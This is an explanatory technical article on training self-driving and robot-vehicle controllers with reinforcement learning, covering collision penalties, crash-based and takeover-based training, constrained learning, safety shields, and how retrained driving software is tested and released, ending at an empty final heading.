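# Training Self-Learning Vehicle Controllers on Crashes, and Controlling the Release of Retrained Driving Software

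## How a driving controller learns, and how a new version reaches the road

A driving controller is the function that turns what a vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration. In many current cars, trucks and robotaxis it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that developers set by training instead of writing driving rules. Part of that training now works by trial and error. The controller drives, a formula scores the result, and a program adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The controller has to make mistakes to learn this way, and mistakes in a moving vehicle can hurt people. An executive of Waymo, the robotaxi company, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that physical AI has no refresh button and that its makers have to deal with the consequences of its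 mistakes.

Should a learning controller's failures happen in real crashes on a private site, in a simulator, or on public roads? What should a developer have to show before installing a retrained version in vehicles that people use?

### State, action, reward and episode

For example, a controller may have to turn a car left across oncoming traffic at a junction without traffic lights. Several times a second, it receives a description of the situation, called the state, which covers the car's speed and heading, the shape of the road and an oncoming van. It then outputs an action, such as braking slightly and holding the wheel straight. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy, which is another name for the controller. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the approach until the car clears the junction, hits something or runs out of time.

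Folkers, Rick and Büskens (2019), in *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to drive a research car in a parking lot. The state consisted of seven numbers (including the target's relative position, the current speed and the steering angle) and a coarse grid map of obstacles and drivable ground. Each action set an acceleration and a rate of turning the front wheels. Each step covered a tenth of a second, and an episode ended when the car reached its target, hit an obstacle or the edge of the drivable area, went faster than 12 km/h, or used up 250 steps.

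The reward is the score for each step, and reinforcement learning is training that adjusts the policy to raise the total. The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the traffic the car might encounter and any randomness in its actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a crash three seconds after the decision to pull out counts for about 74% of its full weight. With γ = 0.9 it counts for about 4%, so training would hardly link the crash to the decision.

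For the junction, a simple reward at each step would be:

r = p − k − C·c

where p is progress along the route, k a small charge for each step that passes, and c equals 1 if the car collides in that step and 0 if it does not. C is the collision penalty, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the way, with k = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Waiting for ever then costs 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If C is only 5, driving straight into the van scores better than waiting. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly this failure, in which the accumulated charge for standing still outgrows the penalty for a crash. The chip company NVIDIA suggests a first reward for its open training tools with a weight of +1 on progress, −10 on any collision, −5 on leaving the road and −0.01 on distance from the path in the recorded drive.

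A flat penalty is also the same for a scraped bumper as for a pedestrian struck at speed. One remedy in the review sets the penalty at C × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed at impact. If v is in metres per second, the penalty is 1.5C for contact at 1 m/s and 100.5C at 10 m/s. Other remedies base the penalty on the damage. A simulator can compute this, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that it is extremely difficult to calculate for a real collision. They recommend adding a continuous penalty for risk, such as one that grows as the time to collision shrinks, so that a near miss scores worse than a comfortable gap.

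The formula gives a collision the same number whether or not a real car is damaged. If the episode ends at the moment of contact, nothing that happens afterwards is used in training. A physical run can then add data only from the seconds before contact: how the tyres grip, how long the brakes take and what the sensors pick up. If near misses are also penalised, some of this data can be collected without a crash.

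Folkers and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation to make this adjustment. The current policy drives for a batch of steps (16,384 in their case) with some random variation in its actions. A second network estimates, for each state, how much discounted reward is still to come. The program compares this estimate with what followed each action, and the difference is the action's advantage. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit that discourages large changes in one update. After a collision with the van, pulling out at that distance becomes a little less likely, and the next batch begins.

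### Learning from people and learning from consequences

Imitation learning uses no reward. Developers record human driving, and the program reduces the difference between the controller's actions and the human's. This produces ordinary competence quickly, but it compares the two only along the human's path. In use, the controller's own actions determine the next state, and as NVIDIA explains, small errors can compound. A car that drifts half a metre off the recorded line is in a state that the recording may not contain, and its next action may be worse. Careful drivers also seldom get into serious trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it.

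Reinforcement learning exposes the controller to the results of its own actions, but it works poorly at the start. A controller with random parameters almost never completes a turn, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Folkers and colleagues had to reward the controller just for getting close to the target before they could reward proper speed and smooth steering. For this reason, many developers now train a controller by imitation first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. *World Engine* (2026), a research framework for driving software, trains a controller to imitate recorded drives, then applies reinforcement learning on rebuilt and varied versions of the situations where that first controller failed.

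Several current systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning, according to their developers. Tesla's *Article 39* dossier, which supports the company's request for European exemptions, describes the network in FSD (Supervised) as learning patterns that imitate good human driving. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) adds that version 14.3, launched in April, came with an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Six major carmakers signed up to Momenta technology* (2025), the chief executive of Momenta, a Chinese supplier, credited mass-produced imitation learning for the company's sales and announced a successor based on reinforcement learning. A year later, Momenta began mass production of its R7 system, which it pre-trains on real-world data and then improves by reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator (Momenta, 2026). NVIDIA also used reinforcement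 learning after the initial training of Alpamayo 2 Super, its newest open driving model, which it licenses for commercial use.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving. Waymo now has far more data from driverless trips than from manual driving, and it trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation.

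Software from comma.ai, which makes add-on driver assistance systems, is an exception. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe a policy that trains by driving in a learned simulator, so it encounters the results of its own actions. But the notes mention no reward. The policy learns to predict the actions that the simulator's network outputs, which is closer to imitation.

These statements show that reinforcement learning is used to develop production systems. They contain much less information about how much it affects the way the finished systems drive, and Tesla's statement mentions reinforcement learning in only half a sentence.

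### Where failures happen, and who catches them

A closed course is a private test site with no public traffic. The vehicle, road surface and braking are real, but the other road users are dummies or hired drivers following a plan. Most developers use these sites to check a controller, though a few have trained one on the vehicle itself. The British company Wayve trained a lane-following controller this way, using the safety driver's intervention (a takeover) as the failure signal instead of a crash.

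A failure in simulation uses only computing time, and a developer can repeat it thousands of times. Waymo and Momenta both do their reinforcement learning in simulation. The drawback is the simulation gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in the simulator and how it behaves on a real vehicle. Simulation can also be combined with real driving. Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, drives a real truck on the road while software feeds it synthetic traffic.

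Public roads produce failures that nobody thought to stage or simulate. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that nothing can substitute for driving with no human in the car, because human supervisors and simulators may mask novel situations. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, but the reasoning is sound, because a simulator can produce only what its data and builders have put into it. Driving on public roads also exposes bystanders to risks they have not agreed to.

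What happens when a controller fails on the road depends on who is responsible for the driving. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving while it is active, without a human driver, but only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A driver-assistance system also steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and step in when needed. The usual scale, SAE J3016, puts this kind of assistance at Level 2, and Tesla stresses that the level describes the intended division of responsibility, not technical ability. A company can operate both kinds of system. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists an unsupervised Robotaxi service in Texas and Florida alongside FSD (Supervised), which customers must oversee. When a driver-assistance controller makes a mistake, the customer often takes over. An ADS has no driver to take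 over, so the mistake continues unless the software corrects it.

### Frozen controllers and online learning

A frozen controller's parameters stay the same in use until the developer installs a new version, so it does not learn from its mistakes as it drives. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, said in FreightWaves' *Who is teaching autonomous trucks how to drive?* that vehicles testing on the road "are not learning anything" and would behave the same way if the same scene came up half an hour later. In online learning, by contrast, the parameters keep changing in the vehicle during use, and its behaviour changes without a separate release.

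A car's behavior can change even when its controller is frozen. Waymo treats its detailed maps as one more input and updates them continuously, so a car with the same parameters may approach a junction differently after a map change. But freezing gives the developer a fixed controller to test. With online learning, the controller may change after it passes the test, and two cars that left the factory identical may end up with different controllers.

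### From one failure to the next version

Suppose a robotaxi with a frozen controller turns left too late and an oncoming van has to brake hard, but the vehicles don't collide and nobody is hurt. Someone has to notice the mistake before it can be used in retraining. Waymo uses an automated evaluator, the Critic, to search its driving logs for poor behaviour, and also uses reports from riders and communities.

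The developer then has to turn the event into training data. Waymo's staff and software extract the record, label it and generate better behaviours for the same moment. *World Engine* describes another method, which reconstructs the scene as a simulation where every vehicle can move differently, then produces up to hundreds of variants in which the van drives faster, hesitates or changes lanes. The developer retrains the controller on this material and tests it in simulation, then often on a closed course.

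Testing should end in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo says it deploys an improved driver only after using its safety framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk. A developer can then release the new version to a few vehicles first, and to more only if those perform well. Where the law requires it, an authority must approve the change. When monitoring reveals a new failure, the developer repeats the process.

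Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and its Critic on one foundation model and presents this as a strength. It also warns that without a good Critic, the driver would risk judging its own performance. But a blind spot in the shared model could affect all three, so that the driver might mishandle a situation that the simulator seldom produces and the Critic does not flag. An independent check would have to come from the other evaluation methods and human judgement that Waymo also uses.

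### Why a narrow fix can change behaviour elsewhere

A neural network has no separate compartment for left turns. The parameters that determine how the car crosses this junction also take part in merging, roundabouts and passing parked cars. If retraining shifts the parameters by a small amount Δθ, the controller's output f in some other state s′ changes by roughly

Δf(s′) ≈ ∇f(s′) · Δθ

where ∇f(s′) measures how sensitive the output in that state is to each parameter. The change is zero only if the shift happens to leave alone everything that matters in s′, and nothing in the training guarantees that. A controller that has learned to wait longer for oncoming vans might also hesitate on a motorway slip road, where hesitation is the dangerous choice.

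A small change in output can also grow. If the controller was close to the boundary between going and waiting, a slight shift reverses the decision. Each action affects the next state, so a car that brakes slightly earlier may meet a different gap in the traffic, and the two versions then face different situations from that point on. The older practice of building separate modules for pedestrians, traffic lights and so on limited these effects somewhat, because retraining the traffic-light module did not change the parameters of the others. Waymo now favours fewer, larger models because modules became unmaintainable at scale. It keeps a separate onboard safety layer that checks every path the driving software generates.

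Developers can limit the spread during training. *World Engine* mixes ordinary recorded driving with the rebuilt failures, so that common skills stay in the training material, and it penalises distance from the earlier policy. In simplified form the objective becomes

J(π) − β · D(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the earlier policy, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much that movement costs. Too large a β and the controller cannot learn the fix; too small, and it may lose what it could already do. Even a well-chosen β works on the average over the situations in the training material. A situation that is rare both in the recordings and in the rebuilt failures adds almost nothing to that average, so the policy can change there at little cost. The result may be a regression, a situation that the old version handled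 and the new one handles worse, and a test that only replays the original failure will not find it.

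## Training on a physical vehicle with real crashes and driver takeovers

### What failure adds to recordings of good driving

Two theorems put a number on what the shortage of recoveries in recorded human driving can cost. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes, and a controller trained by imitation departs from the human's action with probability ε in the situations that the human's own driving produces. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of its mistakes can grow with the square of T:

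extra cost ≤ T²ε

At each of the T steps, the controller has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. After that, the car may be in a state that no recording covers, and all the remaining steps, up to T, can also go wrong. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10, equivalent to ten completely failed steps out of 100.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, described a procedure called DAgger that supplies the missing states. The learner drives, an expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the program retrains on the old and new data together. If the controller's error rate is ε in the states that its own driving produces, then

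extra cost ≤ uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. When the expert can put a mistake right almost at once, u is about 1 and the bound falls to 0.1.

Comparing 10 with 0.1 somewhat favours recovery data, because it assumes that ε stays as small in the messy states a learner gets into. The size of u matters more. A car that drifts towards the kerb can steer back, so u is small. A car that has pulled out fifteen metres in front of a van may have no good action left. In that case u can be as large as T, and uTε is no better than T²ε. The theorem therefore strongly supports collecting mistakes that someone can still correct, but gives only weak support for collecting crashes.

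Later theory has changed the error bounds but not that conclusion. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that with a different training loss, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, learning from recordings alone can reduce the growth in error from T² to T. Their main results assume that the controller's network can represent the expert's policy exactly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that such results suit discrete choices but fit continuous control badly, and steering is continuous. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this. Driving therefore does seem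 to need data from off the expert's path, though data from half a metre away already counts.

### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) flew a hobby drone with a protective hull into objects 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. This took about 40 hours of flying, or one crash every 13 seconds. The drone took off, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and flew in another direction. After training a first controller on these flights, the researchers let it fly the drone, so later collisions came from the controller's mistakes.

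The program used each crash only to mark the time of impact, which an accelerometer detected. It labelled the images from the start of each flight as safe for flying straight on and the last images before contact as unsafe, and discarded the ones in between. A neural network learned to tell the two groups apart through ordinary classification, with no reward or collision penalty. In flight, the drone applied the network to the left part, the whole and the right part of each camera image and turned towards the side with the better score.

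The researchers compared the resulting controller with one that estimates depth from the camera image and with people who flew using the same image. The table gives the average distance flown before a collision, in metres.

| Test site | Depth estimates | Crash-trained | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (also used in training) | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
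| Building entrance (also used in training) | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Corridors with right-angle turns | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The glass doors are the best argument for real contact, because glass easily registers as open space in a depth estimate, while flying into it gives the drone a correct label. Gandhi and colleagues showed that collisions make good labels, but they did not train the same network on flights that stopped just short of the obstacle, so it is unclear how many of the 11,500 collisions the drone needed.

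*Collision Replay* (2021) also used collisions, but trained a model to predict how many steps remain before one happens. This model did slightly better than the drone study's method on the simpler question of whether a collision is near or far. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.66 against 0.62 with the threshold at eight steps, and 0.86 against 0.85 at two. The useful information again comes from the approach to the obstacle.

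Gandhi and colleagues could use their method because a new hull is cheap and easy to fit. The method is impractical for a car, because nobody could replace its front end every 13 seconds.

### Takeovers as the failure signal

A safety driver's takeover can mark when the controller failed, without a crash. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, used takeovers this way at Wayve with a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg electric two-seater, on 250 metres of private road. The reward was forward speed. An episode ended when the driver took control or the car went faster than 10 km/h. The only penalty for a takeover was losing the reward the controller would have earned by driving on.

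The controller started from random parameters and used one camera. After each takeover, the driver steered back to the middle of the lane, which took about 10 seconds, while the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds on the update. The best version, which first compressed each image into a short code, drove the whole route without a takeover after 11 episodes, which covered 195.5 metres and took 15 minutes. A version that worked from raw pixels needed 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the driver still had to take over once. Holding the wheel straight led to 11 takeovers, so the route required some steering.

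These figures are for the best run of each version, and the team had already found suitable training settings in a simulator. The task was also one of the easiest in driving. Kendall and colleagues note a more fundamental limit, which is that the training signal weakens as the controller improves because takeovers become rarer.

One way round this is to learn more from each takeover. When a driver intervenes, the record contains both the action the controller proposed and the one the driver applied. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trained an unmanned ground vehicle without any reward function. It pushes the estimated value of the driver's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. At steps without a takeover, the value is roughly the discounted value of the next step. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads to an overridden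 one ten steps later gets a value of about −0.9. The driver's judgement therefore also affects the values of earlier actions, where the mistake often began. The method needs a person to watch all the time, which Li and colleagues count among its main problems.

Drivers also sometimes misjudge when to take over, intervening late or when the car was about to do the right thing. Kendall and colleagues gave their driver an "undo" command for episodes that ended for reasons other than a driving error, such as another motorist wanting to use the road. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem on a larger scale in *Improving While Deployed*, which used 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In the raw logs, navigation accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers and obstacle avoidance for only 22.3%, so the number of takeovers is a poor substitute for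 the number of near-crashes.

To fix this, they edited the record before training on it. They shifted each human correction earlier in half-second steps, added variations on the controller's own plans, and trained a second network to rank the alternatives. They replaced the car's actual driving with an alternative only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only when the alternative scored clearly higher. In scenes rebuilt from real drives, the original controller succeeded 70.87% of the time. Copying the takeovers as recorded raised this to 75.30%, and training on the edited record raised it to 81.60%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from treating the human correction as flawed. The comparison was simulated, so the size of the gain on the road is unknown.

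### Small cars that practise alone

A one-tenth-scale car can be allowed to fail without a safety driver. *FastRLAP* (2023) described a system that records one slow lap and then aims to learn fast driving within 10 to 20 minutes of practice. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) did all the training on the car's own processor instead of using an outside workstation. Their learned controller adds a correction to the output of a conventional one. The car fails if the centre of its rear axle crosses the track boundary or if it points too far away from its planned line. A safety filter then hands control back to the conventional controller.

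The car learned quickly from real failures. One battery charge of practice, 20 to 33 minutes of driving, cut the best lap on a 41-metre track from 10.41 to 9.26 seconds. The faster controller was less reliable than the conventional one, which drove 20 clean laps without a fault. It crossed the track boundary a few times, mostly by cutting corners, before it completed 20 clean laps. Much of what the controllers learned applied only to the track they trained on. When the researchers moved three of them to another track, with the same tyres, only one beat the conventional controller, and the other two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the runs. Another battery charge of practice on the new track fixed this.

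In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) let the car hit the walls during training. Their car is also one-tenth scale, and it drives at up to 3 m/s on loops bounded by flexible hoses. After a collision, a separate program backs the car away from the wall, and training resumes. Training ran for up to 900 episodes, during which people only placed the car on the course and changed its batteries.

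Their main finding concerns the arithmetic of a collision. Training programs usually treat a crash as the end of the episode, and so give all later driving a value of zero. But this car was driving again within seconds. *ReBound* therefore sets the target value of the action that caused the collision at

r + γᴸ · V(state after recovery)

where r is the reward at that step, including any collision penalty, V is the estimated value of driving on, and L is one plus the number of steps that recovery takes. In their simulated version of the track, recovery took 38 steps on average, or about two seconds. With γ = 0.99 the collision then costs about a third of the value of later driving. The usual method deducts all of it, which amounts to an extra penalty that nobody wrote into the reward.

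On the real track, the *ReBound* controller averaged 2.00 m/s, compared with 1.36 m/s for the same algorithm with the usual target. In simulation on this track, 3% of its test runs ended in a collision, compared with 70% with the usual target. *ReBound* had fewer collisions even though its target penalizes them less. Honda and colleagues attribute this to more accurate value estimates near the wall, since a network can learn a gradual drop in value more easily than a sudden one. The real-track comparison used only one training run per method, while the simulated comparison used five.

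Only the driving policy learns in this system. The program that resets the car is fixed and hand-designed, and it works as long as neither the car nor the track is damaged. Honda and colleagues leave irrecoverable failures to future work. These seem to be a different problem, because in their formula one minute of recovery at 20 steps a second makes γᴸ smaller than 1 in 100,000. *ReBound* and the usual method therefore give practically the same result for a full-size car that needs a tow truck.

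### How large the penalty must be, and how many crashes it takes

For such a car the size of the collision penalty C still matters. Suppose a hasty policy earns a reward of 1 per trip and crashes once in 1,000 trips, while a cautious policy earns 0.9 and crashes once in 10,000. The cautious one scores higher only if

0.9 − C/10,000 > 1 − C/1,000

which requires C to exceed about 111. With C = 10, training favours the hasty policy by 0.99 to 0.899, however realistic its crashes are.

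A reward that contains only the penalty fails in another way. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to retrain an older design whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. On the test routes, the car averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached a destination.

Huang and colleagues also tested their own method without the collision penalty. In this method, a network that relates images to language scores how dangerous each scene looks, and the reward favours lower speeds when the danger is greater. The network is used only during training. With the collision penalty set to zero, the controller completed 50% of the test routes, compared with 57% with the penalty. It had the same 0.20 collisions per episode, but its average impact speed was lower, at 0.69 km/h compared with 1.75 km/h. The results varied so much between training runs that these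 differences may be due to chance.

So a reward that reflects danger early can largely replace a collision penalty, at least in this simulator. However, hitting another vehicle still carried the implicit penalty that Honda and colleagues identified, because it ended the episode and forfeited all later reward. Only collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists carried no penalty of any kind. An average training run contained 476 of these collisions, so training without the penalty still involves crashes. The method also did not produce a generally competent driver. Even with the penalty, it completed only about 6% of the routes in four towns where it had not trained.

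Measuring a policy's crash rate from real crashes is also slow. If a developer observes k crashes, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k of that rate, so a standard error of 20% requires 25 crashes. For a policy that crashes once in 1,000 encounters, that means about 25,000 encounters. If each takes two minutes, including the reset, the test takes five weeks of continuous driving and wrecks 25 cars. A policy ten times safer needs 250,000 encounters for the same precision. The developer also has to restart the count whenever the policy changes, and Folkers and colleagues updated their parking-lot controller every 16,384 steps.

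Learning takes less data than choosing between two good policies, which requires a precise crash rate for each. The value network pools evidence from similar states and can update without a precise rate. Staging collisions would not help with the choice, because a staged crash doesn't show how often the controller would have caused it. Crashes are common while a controller is bad, as in the drone's random flights, but become rare as policies improve and the remaining differences are the ones that matter.

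### Whether deliberate crashes are worth having

A serious argument for crashing real cars is that real collisions include physical effects that a simulator can only approximate, such as a tyre at the limit of its grip, a brake that responds late or a radar echo from a wet barrier. Hildisch et al. and Honda et al. both trained on physical cars because sliding tyres and delayed controls are hard to simulate well.

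A car that skids across an empty wet surface provides the same data on grip and braking as one that skids into a wall. Only a collision can add data on the impact and the seconds after it, including how the car spins and whether its sensors and brakes still work. A controller could use such data to avoid a second collision, provided that its training episodes continue past contact.

However, real crashes are expensive, so they provide few samples. They also damage the car, which changes how it behaves, while reinforcement learning relies on the same action in the same state having the same range of results from one episode to the next. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears to move sideways by almost 90 centimetres. After a few crashes and repairs, the controller is learning to drive a car that differs from the ones customers own. The crash targets are also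 unrealistic. A pedestrian may hesitate, look up or jump back, but a dummy on a rail moves on a fixed schedule that the controller can learn.

Scale models are the cheapest way to train on physical crashes. A 4 kg model at 3 m/s carries 18 joules of energy, while a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h carries about 145,000, so the model can hit a wall and keep driving. Scale models are therefore excellent for comparing learning methods, as *ReBound* did. But if a controller trained on a model can fail on a second track with the same car and tyres, there is little reason to expect it to work in a vehicle several hundred times heavier.

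Driving slowly protects a full-size car, but it also eliminates most of the physical effects that justified using one. With firm braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about half a metre from 10 km/h and about 14 metres from 50 km/h. At walking pace or slightly faster, the tyres seldom come near their grip limit.

A better option is a soft target, such as a foam car or dummy that comes apart when struck. A real vehicle, with real tyres and sensors, can hit it at full speed and stay more or less intact. This gives the developer an unmistakable failure label after a realistic approach. However, hitting foam doesn't reproduce the physics of a real impact, and the target still doesn't behave like a person.

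Training with driver takeovers keeps the vehicle at real speed and can include real road users. The Twizy experiment shows that takeovers are enough to teach a simple task from scratch, and Ren and colleagues found that errors in their timing can be partly corrected. Their main limitation is that they cannot cover events that happen faster than the driver can react. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres in that time, too far to take over for a child who runs out ten metres ahead. For that case, a developer can use soft targets and simulated crashes.

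Deliberately crashing a full-size car into something hard therefore teaches a controller very little that a cheaper failure would not. The exception is how the vehicle behaves after the first impact. Even there, it probably makes sense to wreck only a few well-instrumented cars and use the data to correct a simulator.

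## Limiting what a controller may do while it learns

A safety driver reacts after the vehicle has begun an action, but a program can check the action before it reaches the brakes or steering. The vehicle can then learn by trial and error without carrying out its worst errors. Alternatively, developers can leave the actions unrestricted and include a limit on crashes in the training goal. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a modified goal suits robots that can tolerate a few failures, but that developers have to restrict the actions where even one failure is unacceptable.

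### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning takes safety out of the reward and counts it separately. Each step produces a reward r and a cost c, and the program looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] subject to E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] ≤ d

where d is the expected cost that the developer will accept. In practice the program maximises reward − λ(cost − d). It raises λ when the measured cost exceeds d and lowers it when there is room to spare, so λ does the work of the collision penalty C and nobody has to guess its value. Guessing is awkward. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, tried several penalties for a simulated left turn that earned a reward of 1. With a penalty of 5 the car never left its starting position, and no setting that kept it moving at a reasonable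 pace eliminated collisions.

But d only limits the average cost per episode. Suppose c is 1 in the step where the car crashes and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting. The expected cost of an episode is then the probability of a crash, so d = 0.001 permits an average of one crash per 1,000 episodes, or about ten in a training run of 10,000. Those crashes can all happen in the same situation. If a child runs into the road in one episode out of 1,000, a policy that hits every child but never crashes otherwise satisfies the limit exactly. The policy can exceed even this limit during training, because λ rises only after the program has measured too much cost. Setting d to zero does not prevent this, since the program still estimates the cost from episodes it has already driven.

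A cost that starts before contact is more useful. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, built one for steering round a stationary obstacle on a slippery road. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car. A network learned from the recordings to estimate the worst violation still to come from each state, whether a collision or a loss of stability. The cost is zero while the network estimates that a safe way out exists, and rises towards 1 otherwise. About 35% of the trajectories in the data count as collisions, but the calculation treats both car and obstacle as rectangles three metres wide, roughly a metre wider than a real car, so a run could be labelled a collision without any contact.

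Jiang and colleagues then trained the controller in simulation. It reached its target in all ten test runs, while a version whose cost depended only on the current state did so in seven of ten. Neither version hit the obstacle. On the real car, at 15 m/s with electronic stability control off, the controller passed the obstacle with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, against 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner. This was a single comparison, made after the controller had stopped learning. The constraint helped to produce a good controller, but it could not have protected the car before the controller had learned to drive well.

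### What a shield does at each step

A shield, or safety filter, is a program that sits between the controller and the vehicle and checks every action. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a broken-down van 22 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 m/s², but 0.3 seconds pass between the command and full braking. The controller selects an acceleration of 3 m/s² for the next tenth of a second.

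The shield's model first predicts the result: the car will be 20.6 metres from the van and moving at 14.19 m/s. It then checks whether the car could still stop from there:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a) = 14.19 × 0.3 + 14.19²/(2 × 6) ≈ 21.0 m

The car would need 40 centimetres more than it has, so the shield blocks the action.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes three ways a shield can handle unsafe actions. Masking removes them before the controller chooses, replacement swaps a blocked action for a safe one such as hard braking, and projection applies the closest safe action. In this example, projection would cut the acceleration to just under 1.4 m/s². The car would then have to brake at the next step and would stop with its bumper practically touching the van, which is why shields add a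 margin. In the paper's traffic simulations, a replacement shield triggered emergency braking about 66 times per 1,000 vehicle steps and the paper's own projection shield about 3 times, with almost the same traffic flow.

A safety driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have to act 37 metres from the van, while the shield can wait until the car is about 20 metres away. The controller can therefore practise in 17 metres of road where a safety driver would be too late to prevent a crash. Delayed sensor data reduces that distance. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that allow for delayed observations and tests them in CARLA.

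Finally, the controller learns from the result, and the program has to credit the right action. If it credited the proposed acceleration with the safe stop that followed, the controller would learn that accelerating towards a van is harmless. One solution is to assign the reward to the action the vehicle carried out. Another is to record the blocked action as well, with a penalty.

### Three studies from 2019

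Isele and colleagues, at Honda's research institute, used masking for a left turn at a junction without signs. Five times a second, the controller could wait or set off at one of three accelerations. The shield predicted where other cars would be if they held their speed, surrounded each with a zone of uncertainty that grew with time, and masked any acceleration that would make these zones overlap with the turning car's own. Training took 20,000 simulated trials and produced no collisions. In one version, the reward grew with the distance to other cars. The controller in that version learned to keep more distance than the shield required, and passes closer than 10 metres largely disappeared after about 7,000 trials.

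The team then ran the trained controller on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. All the learning had happened in simulation, and so did all the reported measurements. The guarantee is also weaker than the clean record suggests. With m other cars, the probability that at least one leaves its predicted zone is at most

m / (2κ²)

where κ is the width of the safety margin, measured in standard deviations of the random part of a driver's motion. In the study's own example κ is about 7.6, which gives 0.9% for each car, even after crediting the other driver with some evasive action. The bound is loose because it assumes very little about the shape of the errors. It does assume that other drivers are not trying to cause a collision.

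Bouton and colleagues calculated the risk of each action in advance. They divided positions and speeds at a junction into a grid and worked backwards from the goal to find P(s, a), the highest probability of completing the turn without a collision after taking action a in state s:

P(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each s′. The controller could choose only actions with P above 0.9999. If none qualified, a fallback policy took over.

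In 10,000 simulated turns with another car and a pedestrian, the shielded controller had no collisions and took 28 steps on average. An unrestricted controller took 22 steps and collided in 0.96% of runs. Bouton and colleagues also tested a policy that picked at random from the permitted actions. It had no collisions either, but took 87 steps. The safety therefore came from the shield, and learning only made the turns faster. The 10,000 runs without a collision do not confirm the 0.9999 figure, because a policy with exactly that level of risk would have no collisions in 10,000 runs 37% of the time.

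Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied lane changes on a simulated two-lane road. They used a supervisor that predicted whether a driver stuck behind a slow car would pull out. It replaced an unsafe lane change with staying in lane and unsafe acceleration with slowing down, and stored each blocked action in the training data as though it had caused a crash. No training episodes ended in a collision with the supervisor, compared with 129 of 1,500 (8.6%) without it, though the paper elsewhere gives the latter figure as 14.5%.

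The prediction came from a model of how drivers weigh the regret of a collision against the regret of being stuck. Chen and colleagues fitted it to one person's choices in a driving simulator, and it matched 83% of them. They then used the same model to control the simulated drivers, so the supervisor was predicting drivers who behaved as its model assumed. The absence of collisions is therefore weak evidence of how the supervisor would perform in real traffic.

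### Learning behind a shield on a physical vehicle

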